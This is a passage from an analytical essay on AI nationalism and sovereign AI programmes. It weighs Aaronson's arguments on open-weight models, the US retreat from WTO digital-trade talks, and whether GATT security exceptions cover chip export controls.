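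Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, agrees with Aaronson. In *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, Omaar objects to Britain's plan to favour computing facilities on British soil, because a server's location doesn't guarantee its security. That is true, but it helps American providers less than Omaar suggests. The CLOUD Act, a US law, lets American authorities obtain data that American firms hold anywhere in the world, so the nationality of a server's owner may matter more than its location. Omaar also admits that American protectionism encourages others to seek sovereignty, and cites British businesses that wanted domestic AI because they feared trade disputes with the United States.

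All these writers focus on security and money. *AI Nationalism and the Multipolar Future*, an opinion article in E-International Relations, accepts Aaronson's warning that such policies may backfire but considers her economic focus too narrow. It says China and India want AI that reflects their own values and political systems. India supports both tools for its many languages and projects to digitize old manuscripts, while China requires algorithms to embody "socialist core values".

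None of this refutes Aaronson, because a policy with a cultural aim can still hamper foreign developers and slow innovation. But the aim affects whether the policy should be judged to have backfired. India's government might accept a slightly worse model that works well in Tamil. As the Chinese example shows, a government's idea of national values may differ from its citizens' idea, particularly if those citizens criticize the ruling party.

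### What the programmes have delivered

So far, governments have announced much more than they have built. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found a significant gap between national strategies and the capacity to carry them out, and many projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. Canada has roughly 10% of the world's top AI researchers but attracts under 2% of global AI venture capital, by Rohozinski's figures. In Europe, electricity can cost two or three times what it does in the United States or China. McNeil also quotes a June 2026 report in which the European Commission expects European businesses and public authorities to "continue to rely on US AI providers". The French company Mistral runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres but hasn't kept pace with its American and Chinese rivals.

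Sovereign AI has had some modest successes. In September 2025 Switzerland released Apertus, a fully open model that it trained on a national supercomputer, using text in more than 1,000 languages. The United Arab Emirates had earlier produced a well-regarded open model, Falcon. Small rich countries can evidently build a working model, but keeping it up to date is harder, as Aaronson warned, because the infrastructure needs continual investment.

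Downloading someone else's model is much cheaper than building one. Once a government has an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody abroad can switch it off, and local developers can adapt it. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal further trained a version of the Chinese model Qwen on 20 African languages. Chinese labs publish many of the best open-weight models, so a country that Aaronson treats as a leading AI nationalist is giving foreigners one of the most useful parts of an AI system. Her division of countries into haves and have nots doesn't account for this very well, although foreign developers who sell similar models now have to compete with free ones.

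Open-weight models don't end dependence. A country still needs chips to run them, which may require an American licence. It also needs the Chinese lab to keep publishing, unless it can improve the model itself. How much this matters depends on the use. A ministry that wants to translate forms can probably manage for years with a free model some way behind the best. An agency that has to find weaknesses in its power grid's software before an attacker does may need the best model available. Washington showed in June 2026 that it could withdraw models of that kind.

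## Effects on trade rules, trust and international AI governance

Most of the countries with AI nationalist policies have signed the OECD's AI Principles, which commit them to trustworthy AI, yet they favour local firms. Aaronson doubts that other countries will keep trusting them, and thinks distrust makes it harder to agree on shared rules.

The argument conflates trust in AI systems with trust in how governments treat each other's companies. The OECD Principles mainly concern AI systems, which should be safe, transparent and respectful of human rights. A government can hold its developers to these standards and still reserve its supercomputers for local start-ups. Aaronson's complaint is about the treatment of foreign companies, and governments' promises about that are in trade agreements. The Principles do ask governments to cooperate across borders, so she has some basis for the charge,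 but signing them doesn't commit a country to an open market.

Aaronson's best-documented example of a government losing trust is the United States, after its 2023 decision about digital trade, though she doesn't try to measure trust.

### The US retreat on digital trade

About 90 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) were then negotiating rules for electronic commerce. The United States had backed proposals to protect cross-border data flows and to limit data localization and forced disclosure of source code. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, lists non-discrimination as a fourth topic. American negotiators dropped their support on 25 October, as Leblond recounts in *After USTR's move, global governance of digital trade is fraught with unknowns*.

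Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, wanted "policy space" while the country decided how to regulate technology companies. Tai said that getting ahead of that debate would probably be "policy suicide". *USTR Tai's Justification to Take a Time-out on Digital Trade* (2023), from the think tank ITIF, quotes this remark and disputes it.

In a December 2023 Fortune article, *The U.S.-led Digital Trade World Order is Under Attack*, Aaronson called the decision a mistake. The United States had promoted the free flow of data since 1997, and she reported that its allies were confused. Their confusion was understandable, because on 14 November, three weeks after the retreat in Geneva, the US and Japanese governments jointly promised to keep making it easier for data to cross borders.

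In *Americans Benefit From WTO Rules Governing the Free Flow of Data*, Aaronson (2024) responds to the case for policy space made by Lori Wallach and Daniel Rangel, who feared that the proposals would put binding limits on privacy law, competition rules and AI oversight. She argues that the United States could regulate at home while it negotiated abroad because trade agreements contain exceptions.

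An exception in a trade agreement gives a government less freedom to regulate than Aaronson implies. The government may have to argue the exception as a defence before a WTO panel years after passing a law. Legislators who expect to lose may weaken the law in advance. Wallach and Rangel's worry is therefore reasonable even if every agreement has the exceptions she describes.

Aaronson also wants WTO rules because she thinks they would improve AI. Developers train chatbots largely on text from the web, where some people hardly appear. In 2022, 34% of the world's population had never used the internet, and most of them lived in rural parts of developing countries. Aaronson thinks developers can fill such gaps only if a multilateral agreement gives them access to more of the world's data. But people who have never been online have left few records, so a rule about data flows would add little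 data about them. It would help more with data that already exists but can't be sent abroad, such as a hospital's medical records.

Leblond, a CIGI senior fellow like Aaronson, thought the American retreat made a WTO agreement more likely, and negotiators did settle a text in July 2024. Their February draft had left out data flows, localization and source code, and according to Bot Populi they had agreed on 13 other topics. The United States still declined to support the July text, partly because it wanted a stronger exception for essential security.

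The episode is also an odd example of how AI nationalism affects trust. Tai wanted freedom to regulate companies that were mostly American, and no foreign developer lost access to anything. If allies trusted the US government less afterwards, it was because it had abruptly reversed its position, which a government can do without favouring its own firms.

Stephen Weymouth, a political economist at Georgetown University, gives more weight to the power of private firms and argues that governments are forming techno-blocs in response to it. If so, better relations between governments would only partly solve the problem. Countries would still want to control the companies, and trade rules that limited that control might make them warier.

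### Whether trade law allows these policies

In a table of eight policies, Aaronson considers whether each is allowable under exceptions to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's agreement on goods. For chip controls, she cites the national security exception. The United States would need an exception because the GATT generally forbids members from banning exports or treating one member worse than another.

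The exception is Article XXI, which Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025) reprint in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*. It lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations:

- The action relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
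- The government takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The words "which it considers" could mean that a government decides everything for itself, including whether there is an emergency. A WTO panel first ruled on this in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that a panel had no power to review a national security claim. The United States, which wasn't a party to the dispute, also argued that panels couldn't judge such claims.

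The panel disagreed. It accepted that the government invoking the exception has discretion over what is necessary, but held that whether a war or emergency exists is a matter of fact, which a panel can check. If governments could decide that for themselves too, the list of situations would not limit them. The panel found support in the 1947 negotiations, when the American delegate warned against an exception so wide that it "would permit anything under the sun" and said the drafters had tried to stop governments from using it to protect their industries.

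The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes don't qualify unless they raise defence, military or public-order interests. The panel also expected a government to invoke the exception in good faith, for a measure plausibly connected to its security. Russia won the case because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 qualified as an emergency.

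On chips, the United States could first rely on the clause about military supplies. The word "indirectly" helps its case, since a chip that a Chinese cloud company buys may end up running military software. But the panel understood "relating to" as a close and genuine relationship between means and ends, and the controls also block chips that would have served only civilian customers. American officials would have to argue that they can't reliably tell military from civilian uses, though their exemption for shopping and social media recommendation systems suggests that they sometimes can.

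The other route is to call relations with China an emergency, and tension over Taiwan might be enough. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade-law blog, called the panel's definition a seemingly "low standard" that the United States could meet even in the dispute over its steel and aluminium tariffs. Later panels were stricter, ruling in December 2022 that the situation behind those tariffs was not an emergency of the required kind. Advanced chips have a much clearer military use than ordinary steel, so the American case would be stronger this time, though the government's 25% share of H200 sales would be awkward to explain. Aaronson's entry is plausible, but the question isn't settled.

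On 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings, China requested WTO consultations in *United States - Measures on Certain Semiconductor and Other Products* (2022). Kanth (2022), in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, reported China's claim that the United States was stretching the idea of national security too far. A US spokesman told Reuters that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for such issues, a statement reproduced in PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*. Taiwan, which had 26% of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021, asked to join the talks. In its answer, the USTR again reserved the American position on national security.

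The case doesn't appear to have gone beyond consultations, and a victory might have been worth little to China. *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* explains that some trade disputes never end because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's top court for them. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to a court with no judges. This is better evidence for Aaronson's worry about trust than the digital trade episode. If a powerful member can decide for itself when security excuses it from the rules, and nobody can enforce a ruling against it, other members have less reason to rely on those rules.

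The entry on privacy laws is less careful. Aaronson says the GATT's "privacy exceptions" allow them, but the GATT has no express privacy exception. The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) does, and it is the more relevant agreement because most trade in data is trade in services. Her "yes" is also too confident, because a government using the GATS exception has to show that its measure is necessary and doesn't discriminate arbitrarily between countries in similar conditions. The EU lets personal data flow freely to Japan but not to India, and it would have to justify the difference.

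A more serious problem with the subsidy entry is that it relies on the WTO's subsidies agreement, which covers goods, while cheap time on a supercomputer is largely a service. Aaronson thinks subsidies for AI infrastructure may be "actionable" under that agreement, meaning that another member could challenge them if they harmed its interests. China used the agreement in March 2024 to challenge American tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, in a case the USTR summarizes in *Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act*. The GATS, which covers services, has no comparable subsidy rules. It requires a country to treat foreign suppliers as well as its own only in sectors where the country has promised to, and the EU's promises let it restrict subsidies to companies established in Europe.

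A start-up in Toronto that can't use an EU supercomputer therefore probably has no case. The subsidies agreement could still apply to public money for a chip factory, or to aid that requires a data centre to buy local chips. But governments have not agreed a rule on computing time, so they can hardly be breaking one, and this gap in the law supports Aaronson's call for new rules better than her table does.

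### Internationalism and rivalry

Aaronson ends both versions of her argument by recommending "AI internationalism", a term she doesn't define. She seems to mean that governments should negotiate rules for data together, let researchers collaborate across borders and treat AI as a public good. She notes that the number of joint Chinese and American AI research projects quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, though national security concerns have since slowed the growth.

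Aaronson's 2024 paper closes with a hopeful sign, a State Department strategy for cyberspace and digital policy published as she was finishing the paper. The strategy called for "digital solidarity", the idea that partners should support each other in technology instead of each seeking self-sufficiency. Her 2025 article omits the strategy. By then Donald Trump was president again, and his administration preferred to sell its partners American systems. In July 2025 he ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications.

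The export programme doesn't fit Aaronson's prediction neatly, because it gives foreigners more AI. A country that buys a package may be better off than one with nothing, but it becomes more dependent on a single government. Washington cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, so a careful buyer would want to know what would happen in another cutoff.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, saw no conflict between competing with China and cooperating with others. In an October 2024 speech that Aaronson discusses, Sullivan listed an AI code of conduct with the G7 countries, work on AI safety with about 24 countries, a declaration on military AI that about 50 countries had endorsed, and a UN resolution that passed unanimously. American officials also met regularly with Chinese officials to discuss AI. Aaronson calls this a mixed message because the restrictions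 on China stayed in place.

Events in 2024 support Sullivan's view. China co-sponsored the American resolution at the UN, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one a few months later. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. All of this happened while the chip controls were in force. But these agreements were easy to reach, since none was binding and none required either side to share anything valuable. Aaronson's prediction is more likely to hold for negotiations over data, where each side would have to give something up.

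Cooperation did weaken in 2025, but mostly because the United States objected to regulation, a reason Aaronson hadn't given. At the AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance complained that policymakers worried too much about AI's risks and said they should regulate less. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the closing declaration, which China signed. There is little sign that anger about favouritism towards local firms played a part.

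Other governments have continued to cooperate on AI governance to some extent, without the support of the United States, the country Aaronson most wanted to persuade. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on how to govern it, while American officials rejected the idea of international control.

The United States and China discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026, so rivalry hasn't ended contact between them. Reported Chinese plans to restrict exports of the country's most advanced models fit Aaronson's argument better. If China carried them out, both leading AI powers would be withholding AI from foreigners, and poorer countries could lose the free models that many of them rely on. China had not restricted all of these models by December, when anyone could still download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

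The WTO has studied AI more than it has regulated it. Its World Trade Report 2025 concluded that AI could speed up growth and expand trade. But as Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, how widely people share the benefits will depend on policymakers' choices. Aaronson, who had commented on an early draft of a WTO report on AI, assessed the organization's work in December 2025. She recommended that it work with civil society groups that understand competition policy and data governance, do more research on global problems related to trade, and use its regular reviews of members' trade policies to learn how the world's data markets work. These are much smaller requests than the binding data rules she wanted in 2024, and the WTO could act on most of them without waiting for the United States and China to agree.
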